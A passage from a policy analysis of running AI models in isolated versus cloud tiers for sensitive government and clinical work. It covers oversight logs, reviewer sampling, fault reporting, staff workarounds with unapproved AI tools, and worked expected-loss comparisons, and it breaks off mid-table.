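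The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons may also come to differ from those in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, including a Pentagon directive from January 2023, but NSPM-11 ordered a new version of that directive. If the new version allows something that the old one barred, the Pentagon could regard a use as lawful while OpenAI regards it as a breach. In his January memo, which set the 30-day target for new models, Secretary Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This suggests that in such a dispute the department would want any use it considers lawful to be allowed.

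A court ruling has since strengthened the government's position. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, the district court in California ruled for Anthropic in the case under the first law and found unlawful retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 September that the government had won the case under the second.

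The appeals court decided that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that opposes the ruling. In a dissent, Judge Henderson wrote that the ruling would cover any contractor "willing and able" to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. By that standard, OpenAI could be more exposed than Anthropic was, because OpenAI's filters can block a request, while Anthropic had only a contract. The Pentagon seems to have accepted those filters so far. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he hoped the government would keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

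OpenAI and the government could reduce the conflict by requiring both to agree to each change. OpenAI would write a filter update, the government would test it, and neither could install or remove a filter alone. For emergencies, they could agree in advance that OpenAI may block a new kind of planted instruction for 72 hours, provided the filter refuses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a set of legitimate requests. OpenAI could still look for violations, but it would have to give up the "full discretion" it now claims over its safety stack.

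### Inspectors who cannot read the sources

Government inspectors can check on both the vendor and the user, but secrecy limits them too. Auditors at the US Transportation Department sampled 49 documents marked Secret or Confidential to see whether staff had classified them correctly, as reported in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *DOT Does Not Fully Comply with Requirements of the Reducing Over-Classification Act* (2013). For 33 of the documents, the auditors lacked the clearance to read the sources. They found no wrong classifications among the other 16, but said they could not reach a conclusion.

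Sixteen correct documents are weak evidence, because even if 17 percent of such documents were wrong, a random sample of 16 would have about a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. The 33 unread cases were also the most worrying, because their sources were classified higher than the auditors could see. If someone had copied a Top Secret fact into a document marked Secret, that document would have been in this group.

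The department had reported 1,900 classified documents, and the auditors found another 207 that it had not reported. Before drawing their sample, the auditors excluded all but 248 of these 2,107 documents (about 12 percent), mainly because of the clearances required but also because some were low risk.

The auditors could still check the markings, and found them incomplete on 35 of the 49 documents. Similarly, an inspector of an AI system could confirm that each summary has a label, a date and a named author but be unable to tell whether it is true. To check that, the inspector needs access to everything the model read.

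The department's own inspections were no substitute. Over three years, the Secretary's office reviewed none of the 206 documents that two of its units derived from classified sources. The auditors found only one person assigned to inspections.

### A minimum for an isolated tier

A small office can still oversee an isolated model reasonably well if it covers five things: logs, reviewers, samples, updates and fault reports.

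For each request, the system should keep a local log of the user, the time, the prompt, the answer, the documents the model read and any action it took. It should also log the versions of the model and the filter, so that an investigator can reproduce a fault. The log should carry the highest sensitivity label of anything in it. It should be on a separate machine that the system's administrators cannot alter, since an administrator can be the source of a leak, as Snowden was. The assistant must not be able to search the log, or it could repeat answers that the office has deleted. Ninety days of records would be enough for most complaints, though serious incidents need longer.

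Reviewers need clearance for the model's sources as well as its answers. They should also be independent, so they should not use the system for their own work or report to the manager whose team does. They need the authority to suspend it. A clinic, for example, could ask a doctor from a neighbouring practice to review its system after signing a confidentiality agreement. Any reviewer who cannot open a source should record that, and the office should report the share of cases that nobody could check. The Transportation Department's auditors did this, so readers can see that their 16 clean results are weak evidence.

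Each week, a reviewer could compare 50 randomly chosen answers with their sources. At six minutes per answer, this would take five hours. The chance of finding at least one faulty answer in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the proportion of answers that are faulty. This is the same formula used for mislabelled documents.

| Answers with a serious fault | Chance of finding one in 50 checks | Chance in 200 checks |
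|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |

The reviewer will therefore find common faults within a week and most moderately rare ones within a month or two, but could miss the rarest for a year. These figures apply only if she recognises every fault. If she recognises four in five, the chance of finding a 1 percent fault in a week falls from 39 to 33 percent. She should also read every request that the filter blocked and every action that changed a file, but count those separately because they don't represent ordinary use.

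**Scheduled updates.** Someone should check public warnings about the model every week from an outside machine. The office can install filter and security updates on a fixed day each month and decide every three months whether to replace the model. For dangerous faults, a named person should be able to approve a fix or switch off the affected feature the same day. Staff should run the office's test set on each update and keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

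**Reporting faults without the data.** Suppose a reviewer discovers that the model drops the last row of any table that continues onto a second page. In the radar report, the missing row is secret, but the fault itself probably isn't. She can report it in five steps:

1. She writes an invented document with the same layout, such as a two-page tide table.
2. She runs it on the isolated model to confirm that the last row disappears.
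3. She describes the fault, how often it occurs, and the versions of the model and filter.
4. A colleague with authority to release information checks the description and the tide table against the classification guide.
5. Someone types both afresh on an outside machine and sends them to the vendor or the model's developer. Retyping avoids copying hidden data out with the file.

The vendor can then reproduce the fault and warn other customers without learning anything about the radar. If the developer of an open-weight model does not reply, a clinic can publish its invented example so that other users can test for the same fault.

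Some faults appear only with the real documents, and occasionally even a description of the fault would reveal what an office is working on. A vendor's cleared staff, such as OpenAI's cleared researchers, could examine those cases inside the tier, which is a good reason to have them there even if they can't block anything. They would still need permission to take a general description of the fault back to colleagues who can fix it.

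The office should test the reporting route before relying on it. Twice a year, the security team could secretly add a harmless fault to the system, such as a filter that blocks the word "Tuesday", and time how long a correct description takes to reach the person responsible for outside reports. If nobody reports the fault within a month, real faults are probably going unreported too.

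## Preventing workarounds

Logs, filters and reviewers only cover work that stays in its tier. A workaround is the use of an unapproved tool, or one approved only for less sensitive data, because the approved tool is missing or poor. If staff resort to one because the isolated model is too weak, the organisation pays for that model while the data still goes to an outside vendor, with no record in the organisation's logs.

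### Why a poor tool encourages workarounds

Suppose a clerk has to summarise a personnel file. Let B be the benefit to her of using a better tool, C the trouble of getting the file into it, q the chance that someone catches her and P the penalty. She gains from a workaround when:

B > C + qP

A larger capability gap raises B. If the US official who compared Claude at home with government systems was right, a workaround could save more than three and a half hours. The harm from a leak isn't in the formula because it falls mostly on other people. A conscientious clerk would consider that harm, but she may wrongly believe that the outside tool is safe.

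Workarounds are probably most common in the middle tiers. The clerk's file is on an ordinary office computer with a web browser, so she can paste it into a chatbot in seconds. The radar analyst would have to retype her secret report or photograph the screen, and could go to prison for it.

### Why Pentagon staff used unapproved apps

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (December 2025) reviews seven of the office's earlier reports on staff who used messaging services outside the department's control. Those reports cover messaging and phones, but staff with a poor AI model face much the same temptation to use outside tools.

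When the department sent most staff home at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, some used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops, printers and phones. Parts of the department had not fully tested whether their systems could support so many people working from home, or had not held the practice exercises that its telework policy required. The other reports describe several causes.

| Who used unapproved tools | Stated cause or circumstances | Would a better tool help? |
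|---|---|---|
| Staff working from home in the pandemic | Their offices were unprepared | Yes |
| US Air Force staff in Romania, handling arms shipments to Ukraine | They lacked suitable equipment and a classification guide for the mission | Yes, with a guide |
| Regional commands talking to foreign partners | Approved tools did not meet all their needs, and partners struggled to use them | Yes, if partners can use it |
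| Staff with department phones | Policy and training were inadequate | Only partly |
| The Defense Digital Service | Its director used an unauthorised app and condoned its use | Probably not |

In the last case, 4 of the director's 11 subordinates described a perception that people used the app to avoid records and freedom of information rules. A better official tool would keep records, so it would not attract anyone with that motive. The review also found that some staff chose outside apps because they seemed secure.

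Of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports, 22 were still open in September 2025. Only two of those were about giving staff the right equipment, while 14 involved policies and procedures.

The review also recommended that the department provide messaging tools that meet its operational needs. The tools should be easy to use, support group work, reach people outside the department, keep records, and handle unclassified, controlled and classified information. The acting chief information officer partially agreed, and conceded that current tools did not fully meet commanders' need to send secure unclassified messages to coalition partners. Only a few devices, reserved for senior leaders, can work at several security levels, so most staff are unlikely to get one device for everything soon.

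### A defense secretary with secure tools

Better tools do not prevent every violation. On 15 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed US air strikes in Yemen from a temporary secure room at his home. A companion report by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that he had "multiple means of secure communication" there and an aide whose job was to connect him to other officials. He still used his personal phone to post aircraft types and strike times in a Signal group, two to four hours before the strikes. The group had 19 members, including a journalist added by mistake.

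The details matched an email marked Secret that a commander had sent the evening before over SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret information. Hegseth said he had determined that the details did not need to be classified.

The inspector general accepted that Hegseth had the authority to decide this, but found that he broke the rules against using a personal phone and an unapproved app for nonpublic information. Hegseth declined an interview, and the report does not establish why he chose Signal. One plausible reason is that the other officials were already in the group, since a secure tool is of little use for reaching people who are using another one.

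Hegseth's staff had also installed a system in February that let him view and control his personal phone from his secure Pentagon office. He said it was for non-official messages. Officials told the inspector general that the system met security rules and that the department had removed it by late April, but the inspectors never saw it in use. In the formula, such a system lowers C because it makes the less protected device easier to use.

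### The exception at CISA

In 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put unclassified contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) attributes this account to a Politico report based on four officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. DHS blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but Gottumukkala had asked for special permission soon after he arrived in May. DHS had an approved chatbot, DHSChat, that kept prompts inside federal networks, but it is unclear how well it worked compared with ChatGPT.

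CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". It said he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. The officials said security sensors detected the uploads in August, which fits CISA's date only if the alerts came weeks late. CISA does not deny the uploads in the statements TechRepublic quotes, and the outcome of the department's review is not public.

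Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala to ask why he had needed ChatGPT, what limits applied, which documents he had uploaded and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them. Before granting an exception, an agency should establish why the person needs the tool and what limits will apply. It should then keep a log of the documents uploaded.

### How common unapproved AI use is

The largest recent survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covered more than 32,000 workers from 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). It ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Among employees who used AI, 44 percent said they had used it in ways that broke policies or guidelines, including 13 percent who had done so only rarely,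 and 48 percent said they had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to a public AI tool.

Such behaviour was most common where employers had banned generative AI. Among AI users, 67 percent of those under a ban reported it, compared with 56 percent of those under a policy that guided use and 33 percent of those with no policy. These figures are weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that bans may be ineffective, because people without a policy cannot break one and the percentages leave out everyone who obeyed a ban by not using AI.

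Suppose two offices have 100 employees each. A ban leaves the first with 30 AI users, and 67 percent of them, or 20 people, break the rules. The second allows AI within limits and has 70 users, of whom 56 percent, or 39 people, break the rules. The office with the ban has a higher rate of rule-breaking among its AI users, but about half as many people break the rules there.

In August 2025 the news site Cybernews surveyed 1,003 employed US adults. MarketingProfs reports that 59 percent used unapproved AI tools for work, and that executives and senior managers were the most likely to do so. Of those users, 57 percent said their direct manager knew and supported it. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 52 percent of employees had approved tools, but only 33 percent said those tools fully met their needs. This fits the idea that poor tools encourage workarounds,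 although it doesn't show that people with good tools break fewer rules.

Survey results depend heavily on the wording. In a survey for the software company PagerDuty (2026), 66 percent of 1,250 office workers at large companies had used AI tools they believed were not permitted. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76 percent of 1,020 employees used "personally sourced" tools, which some employers allow. All these surveys count people who have used such tools at least once, but to judge an isolated tier, an organisation needs to know what share of its sensitive tasks are done outside it.

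### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Effect on the formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block outside tools | Raises C, the trouble of a workaround | Staff can use their own phones |
| Alert security staff to uploads | Raises q, the chance of getting caught | The data has often left already |
| Grant narrow exceptions | Replaces some workarounds with approved, recorded use | Limits can be vague or ignored |
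| Provide a better approved tool | Lowers B, the benefit of a workaround | It doesn't help with other motives |

**Blocking** deters some people. In the Melbourne survey, 27 percent of workers never used AI at work, and 14 percent of those (about 4 percent of all workers) said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. But some staff have strong reasons to ignore a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found that some used AI secretly where their companies prohibited it. One explained that switching windows to read a chat message would keep everyone in a meeting waiting. An organisation that bans AI should check whether anyone relies on it for accessibility, and provide an approved alternative.

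Alerts seem to have worked at CISA, where sensors detected the uploads, but they did not prevent the uploads. Alerts also miss a lot. According to an analysis by the software company Zylo, cited by Thomson Reuters, unapproved AI use often takes place inside approved platforms, where ordinary network monitoring may not detect it. It would be safer to hold a marked file before it leaves and show the user which approved tool can handle it.

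**Narrow exceptions** have the least evidence behind them, partly because successful ones rarely make the news. The Defense Department's acting chief information officer admitted that three of its policy documents were confusing about who could grant a waiver for outside messaging apps, and on what grounds. A usable exception would specify the person, the task, the permitted data, the tool and an end date. Software should enforce those limits, because marked files apparently got through at CISA despite the "controls in place".

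**A better approved tool** has the most support, because missing or unsuitable tools were a stated cause in three of the inspector general's cases. The evidence is indirect, since none of those reports compared violations before and after staff received a better tool. The closest comparison comes from a US command that supports Ukraine. After a critical report in 2023, the command wrote procedures telling staff to use approved systems, and a 2024 follow-up found that its security practices had improved. Clear instructions may therefore matter as much as the tool.

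An organisation could get stronger evidence by giving a new tool to half its teams, chosen at random, and comparing workarounds in the two halves after three months. Until someone does this, it makes sense to start with a better tool and use blocking and alerts as a backstop. Managers should follow the same rules, since staff are unlikely to take a ban seriously if their boss ignores it.

### Estimating the workaround rate

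An organisation needs to know how often staff work around isolation before it chooses a tier, because above some rate the workarounds expose more data than isolation protects. The Pentagon has not measured its rate. The inspector general recommended a department-wide assessment of unapproved messaging, but the intelligence and security office said it could not produce an accurate one. Staff may install outside apps on work phones for personal use, so finding an app does not prove that they used it for work, and reading the messages would raise legal and privacy problems. The office also doubted that a survey would be useful.

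The office offered instead to ask leaders, probably in 2027, whether they knew of such use, and to tell them not to ask their staff. The inspector general replied that this was too late and would not gather enough information. The office agreed that such use was probably widespread. In an earlier exercise, 96 percent of the department's responding components had said that their people understood the risks, so the office concluded that the problem was compliance rather than awareness.

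Direct questions tend to produce low figures because people hide behaviour that might embarrass them or get them fired. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes a study in which about 60 percent of students said they used AI, but students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. As KQED points out, they may also have overestimated their peers' use. The Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* raises the possibility that employees exaggerate their AI use where employers encourage it, though few would exaggerate how often they leak secrets.

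A list experiment lets people answer without confessing. The organisation randomly divides its staff into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked through lunch this week". The other sees the same four plus "I put sensitive work into an unapproved AI tool this month". Everyone reports only how many statements are true. If the averages are 1.95 and 2.10, then:

estimated share = 2.10 − 1.95 = 0.15, or 15 percent

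This assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others, as *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a version with two lists to study AI use among paid survey participants. They gave the lists to 1,996 people and asked another 504 directly for comparison.

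Protecting privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 staff and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a direct question. The method would be useless in a clinic with 40 staff, where the margin would be about 62 points.

A security team can use alerts to estimate the share of sensitive tasks that staff try to take to outside tools. Suppose an office's isolated tier handles 920 sensitive tasks in a month, and alerts catch 12 others on their way to outside tools. The team then tries to upload 50 harmless test files with sensitive labels, and the alerts catch 15 of them, or 30 percent. If alerts catch real attempts at the same rate, staff tried to take about 40 tasks to outside tools, or about 4 percent of the month's 960 sensitive tasks.

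| Assumption | Estimated workarounds | Workaround rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts catch everything | 12 | 12/932 = 1.3% |
| Alerts catch 30% | 12/0.3 = 40 | 40/960 = 4.2% |
| Alerts catch 30%, but half of all workarounds happen on personal phones, where they catch none | 12/0.15 = 80 | 80/1,000 = 8% |

The true rate of workarounds could be six times the rate estimated from the alerts, and the share on personal phones is a guess. The office can get a rough upper limit by estimating how many sensitive tasks its staff complete and subtracting those in the isolated tier's log. This is an upper limit because the remainder includes tasks staff did by hand as well as those they did somewhere else.

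A clinic too small for any of these methods can still ask its staff which tasks the local model does too poorly to be useful. Staff can answer without admitting to a workaround, and their answers show where the temptation to use one is strongest.

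## Choosing the tier for a task: a worked comparison of total risk

A workaround rate is hard to interpret without knowing what a leak and a wrong answer would cost. An organisation that can estimate all three can express each tier's risks in dollars per task and add them up.

### The expected loss of one task

Expected loss is the average cost per task over a very large number of similar tasks. For any one tier:

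R = pL + uE + mM + T

- p is the chance of a leak and L is its cost.
- u is the chance that an error gets past review and E is its cost. If the model makes an error with probability e and review catches a share r of errors, then u = e(1 − r).
- m is the chance that planted text manipulates the model and M is the cost of the harm.
- T is the cost of delay, including reviewers' time.

Let 1 stand for the cloud and 2 for the isolated tier. Isolation has the lower expected loss when R₂ < R₁. Putting the leak terms on one side and everything else on the other gives the break-even condition:

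(p₁ − p₂)L > (u₂ − u₁)E + (m₂ − m₁)M + (T₂ − T₁)

The left side is how much isolation reduces the risk from leaks, and the right side is how much it increases the risk from errors, manipulation and delay. If the isolated tier has the same model, tools and speed as the cloud, the right side is about zero and any reduction in leak risk is worth having.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A leak costs $50 million, and its probability per task is 1 in 100,000 in the cloud and 1 in 1,000,000 in the isolated tier. An error costs $20,000. The cloud model makes an error in 2 percent of tasks, and the isolated model in 5 percent. Manipulation and delay add the same risk in both tiers, so the comparison omits them.

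| | Cloud | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | $50 million/100,000 = $500 | $50 million/1,000,000 = $50 |
| Errors, no review | 0.02 × $20,000 = $400 | 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000 |
| **Total, no review** | **$900** | **$1,050** |
| Errors, if review catches 80% | $400 × 0.2 = $80 | $1,000 × 0.2 = $200 |
| **Total with review** | **$580** | **$250** |

Without review, isolation saves $450 per task in leaks but adds $600 in errors. Even an isolated tier that never leaked would be worse overall, because it could save at most $500. With review, the extra errors cost only $120, so isolation is better by $330.

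Realistic differences in the other two terms might not change the result. Suppose planted text does $200,000 of harm once in 10,000 tasks on the isolated model and once in 20,000 in the cloud. That adds an average of $20 per task to the isolated model's total and $10 to the cloud model's. If the slower isolated server also wastes $25 of staff time per task, isolation's advantage falls from $330 to $295 per task.

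### How good the review has to be

The two tiers have equal total risk when 450 = 600(1 − r), where r is the share of errors that review catches. Isolation therefore has the lower total risk only if review catches more than 25 percent of errors. The evidence on how well reviewers catch errors is mixed.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, a fall of about 88 percent. Speech-recognition errors may be easier to spot, since a misheard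 word often makes no sense.

Errors also have to be corrected once they are detected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefit payments, treats detection and correction as separate steps and starts by assuming 80 percent success at each, so together they remove only 64 percent of the errors that AI could detect.

| Share of errors removed | Cloud | Isolated |
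|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $1,050 |
| 25% | $800 | $800 |
| 33% (the doctors' simulation) | $767 | $717 |
| 64% (80% spotted, 80% of those fixed) | $644 | $410 |
| 80% | $580 | $250 |

AI checkers can help catch errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, though Litvak did not count false alarms. An isolated tier could also combine several open-weight models. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. *For the record* notes that people also struggle to spot omissions, so both AI and human reviewers could miss an omitted allergy.

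Review is sometimes worthwhile in one tier and not in the other. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI reviewer in which a full check of a draft took 27 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours. A full check therefore saved time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5 percent, of drafts had an error. With those figures, it would be worth checking the isolated model's work, which has a 5 percent error rate, but not the cloud model's.

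The reviewer also needs enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once output persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. The 80 percent in the formula would then be too optimistic.

### Adding workarounds

Suppose a share w of the isolated tier's tasks escapes to a consumer tool with a leak probability of 1 in 10,000. The tool makes errors at the cloud's rate, and staff still review the results. Each escaped task then has an expected loss of $5,000 for leaks plus $80 for errors, or $5,080. The average over all tasks is:

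R(w) = 250(1 − w) + 5,080w = 250 + 4,830w

This equals the cloud's $580 when w = 330/4,830, or about 6.8 percent. At the security team's lowest estimate of the workaround rate, 1.3 percent, the isolated tier's expected loss would be about $312, and at 4.2 percent it would be about $451. At the team's highest estimate, 8 percent, it would be $636, more than the cloud's.

If reviewers catch only a third of errors, as the doctors in the simulation did, isolation's advantage shrinks to $50, and it disappears at a much lower workaround rate, 1.1 percent.

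The calculation assumes that nobody would use the consumer tool if the organisation offered the cloud tier. Some people probably would, so the office should count only the extra workarounds that isolation causes. A rate above the break-even point does not justify moving secrets to the cloud if a better isolated tool would lower it.

### Changing the leak cost and the error gap

With review, isolation is worthwhile if a leak costs more than about $13.3 million ($120 divided by 9 in a million). Without review, the threshold is about $66.7 million.

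| Cost of a leak | Cloud, no review | Isolated, no review | Cloud, reviewed | Isolated, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $450 | $1,005 | $130 | $205 |
| $50 million | $900 | $1,050 | $580 | $250 |
| $100 million | $1,400 | $1,100 | $1,080 | $300 |
| $1 billion | $10,400 | $2,000 | $10,080 | $1,200 |

Losses from most known breaches are near or below the figure in the top row. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives an average cost of $4.99 million. Pain and Romanosky (2026) put the median annual loss at nearly $3 million and the average for the worst tenth of cases in 2024 at over $28 million. In the US insurance claims behind Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), the median was $83,000, and 2.5 percent of claims exceeded $5 million. Verizon calls its figures a floor because they omit uninsured losses. These sources cover more than leaks of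 documents, but they suggest that an ordinary business with this error gap would often do better with a well-run cloud tier.

The tenfold difference in leak probability may also overstate the benefit of isolation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in IBM's sample of 602 breached organisations, on-premises systems had more breaches than cloud systems. These are counts, not rates, and most of the on-premises systems were probably online. Still, if a clinic's badly maintained server leaked as often as the cloud, the reviewed isolated tier would cost $120 more per task.

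Without review, isolation is better at the original leak cost if its error rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above the cloud's. With review, the limit is 11.25 points. The clinic with 200 test letters estimated this gap at about 2.5 to 11.5 points. If its costs matched this example, the cloud would be better across the whole interval without review, and isolation would be better across nearly all of it with review, so the clinic could choose without a more precise test.

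### Rare disasters and harm to other people

The formula uses the average cost of a leak, which a few disasters can dominate. If 99 leaks cost $100,000 each and one costs $5 billion, the average is about $50 million. An organisation that had seen only the $100,000 leaks would conclude that isolation was a waste of money.

Insurers have the same difficulty. *Cyber Risk* (Lopez, Denuit and colleagues, 2025) cites a French survey in which insurers' losses came to 167 percent of premiums. Without 4 of the 182 claims, the figure was 85 percent. The paper models such losses with a distribution in which the chance of a loss of at least y falls roughly in proportion to 1/y^(1/γ). If γ is above 1, losses ten times as large are less than ten times as rare. Each larger band of losses then adds more to the average than the one before, so the average is infinite.

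If cyber losses are so extreme that their theoretical average is infinite, past losses would be a very poor guide to the real average, even though no real leak costs an infinite amount. The evidence on whether they are this extreme conflicts. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which analyses complaints to the French gendarmerie, finds a finite average. Since an office can't be sure which pattern losses from its own secrets would follow, it should calculate the result for several leak costs, including a disastrous one.

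Much of the harm may also fall on people outside the organisation. In February 2022 a data breach at the UK Ministry of Defence disclosed details of 18,700 people who had applied to its Afghan resettlement schemes. According to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), the ministry expected to resettle 7,355 people as a direct result, at a cost of around £850 million. That figure excludes legal costs and compensation, and it doesn't measure the danger and fear people experienced. The National Audit Office also said the ministry had not provided enough evidence for it to be confident in the estimate.

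Break-even analysis can take such harm into account. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends it when regulators can't put a figure on a benefit. They ask how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then look for upper and lower bounds or for similar cases that already have a value. In the example without review, isolation costs $150 more per task, so to break even, harm to outsiders would have to add about $16.7 million to the cost of each leak. US agencies then valued preventing one death at about $9 million, according to Sunstein. By that standard, an office that expected a leak to kill two informants should isolate the work even without review.

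### Legal bans and unknown probabilities

Sometimes the law makes the comparison with the cloud irrelevant. Sunstein notes that some laws require agencies to act regardless of costs and benefits. Similarly, the radar analyst is not allowed to send a secret report to a commercial cloud, even if the formula favours it. She can still use the formula to choose among the options the law allows, and her office could use it to argue for a better isolated model.

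The probabilities are harder to estimate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a tier leaks less than once in 100,000 tasks, an office would need about 300,000 tasks without a leak. To show that it leaks less than once in 1,000,000 tasks, the office would need about 3 million. It would also have to be sure of noticing every leak.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warned that a similar formula, used to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure against terrorists, could misdirect resources. Multiplying averages can understate the risk because intelligent attackers go after the most valuable targets. Suppose half an office's files would cost $1 million each if leaked and the other half $99 million each, so the average is still $50 million. If attackers make the valuable files leak 19 times in a million and the others once in a million,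 the average leak probability is still 1 in 100,000. But the expected loss is about $941 per task, rather than the $500 found by multiplying the averages. Attackers may also follow the valuable files into the isolated tier and raise its leak probability.

### Fixed rules against case-by-case choice

An organisation could instead drop the calculation and always isolate certain kinds of data. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) observes that decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes, so such a rule can't be dismissed as irrational.

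One reason to choose tiers by rule is to save staff time. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to create than open-ended standards but less to apply. If 100 staff each spent five minutes choosing a tier for ten tasks a day, they would spend about 83 hours a day on it in total. Anyone who wanted the stronger model would also have a reason to guess that a leak is unlikely.

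The other part concerns disasters of unknown probability. Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, lists the conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought this sensible: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the extra gains from the riskier option, and that option has outcomes one can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. A report naming an informant meets these conditions if the isolated model is nearly as good as the cloud model, because the office then gives up only a little quality to avoid a realistic threat to someone's life.

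One argument against a fixed rule is that it can cover too much or too little, as Kaplow discusses. Isolating everything marked Secret would include the harmless guest list but miss a dangerous combination of unclassified facts. Maximin doesn't always settle the choice either, because a weak model can also cause a catastrophe. If a missed radar signal could kill an aircrew, both tiers have a terrible worst case.

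Sunstein also discusses the objection that maximin is trivial. If people can avoid a disaster by giving up almost nothing, they don't need a special rule to justify doing so, and in real disputes they usually have to give up more. Economists have objected that only infinitely cautious people would follow the rule. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the probabilities, but concedes that the objection could hold where they know a disaster's chance is within a small range. He thinks people are rarely completely ignorant of the odds, and suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what people would have to give up to follow the rule.

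An office often knows enough to use a range. In the reviewed example, isolation is the better choice if it prevents more than 2.4 leaks per million tasks ($120/$50 million). If security experts agree only that it prevents between 3 and 50, the whole range favors isolation. If their range is 0.1 to 50, the formula can't determine the better choice, and the office has to decide how much quality it would give up to avoid the worst case.

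The office should probably do the calculation once for each type of task and turn the result into a rule. Staff then follow a list of these rules, which specialists revise when a new model arrives or the measured error rates change. For data whose disclosure could get someone killed, the rule should be isolation, and individual users should not be able to make exceptions. The office must still compare the ways of doing that work inside the isolated tier.

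### A decision sequence

Where the law allows the cloud and its expected loss is clearly lower, the work should go there. Otherwise, an office can try these options in order and stop at the first whose expected loss is lower than those of the permitted cloud and of a person working without AI:

1. **Isolate.** Use the local model alone if its errors are rare or cheap.
2. **Isolate with review.** Add a reviewer who can see the sources, has the time to check them and catches enough errors in a test.
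3. **Split the task.** Send out the hard part if it reveals nothing sensitive and someone with authority can release it.
4. **Move a stronger model inside.** In the main example, closing the 3-point error gap saves $120 per reviewed task. For 10,000 tasks a year, the office could spend up to $1.2 million a year on the better model.
5. **Do without AI.** Have a person do the work if none of the other options is better.

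The last option has its own errors and delays, so the office should measure those too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and warns that correcting an AI draft can take longer than writing the reply.

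### Three tasks

The costs and error rates below are again invented, and the leak probabilities are those of the main example.

A law firm needs a rough translation of a confidential letter about a merger. A leak would cost $5 million, but an error would cost only $500, because a bilingual lawyer will read the original before anyone acts on it. The error rates are 1 percent in the cloud and 2 percent on the firm's server. The expected loss is $55 in the cloud ($50 from leaks and $5 from errors) and $15 on the server ($5 from leaks and $10 from errors). A human translator would cost far more than $15, so the firm can stop at the first step. If the translation were going straight into a contract and an error could cost more than $4,500, the cloud would have the lower expected loss without review, and the firm should try the second step.

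The comparison is closer for the clinical summary. A leak again costs $5 million, and a serious error costs $2,000 on average. In the clinic's test with tools, 11 percent of the isolated model's summaries had such errors, compared with 2 percent of the outside model's. Review takes 4.5 minutes, the average editing time reported in *For the record*, and costs about $11 at $150 an hour. Writing a summary by hand takes a doctor 20 minutes and costs $50, and doctors make errors in 2 percent of the summaries they write this way.

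| Option | Leaks | Errors | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, review catches a third of errors | $50 | $27 | $11 | $88 |
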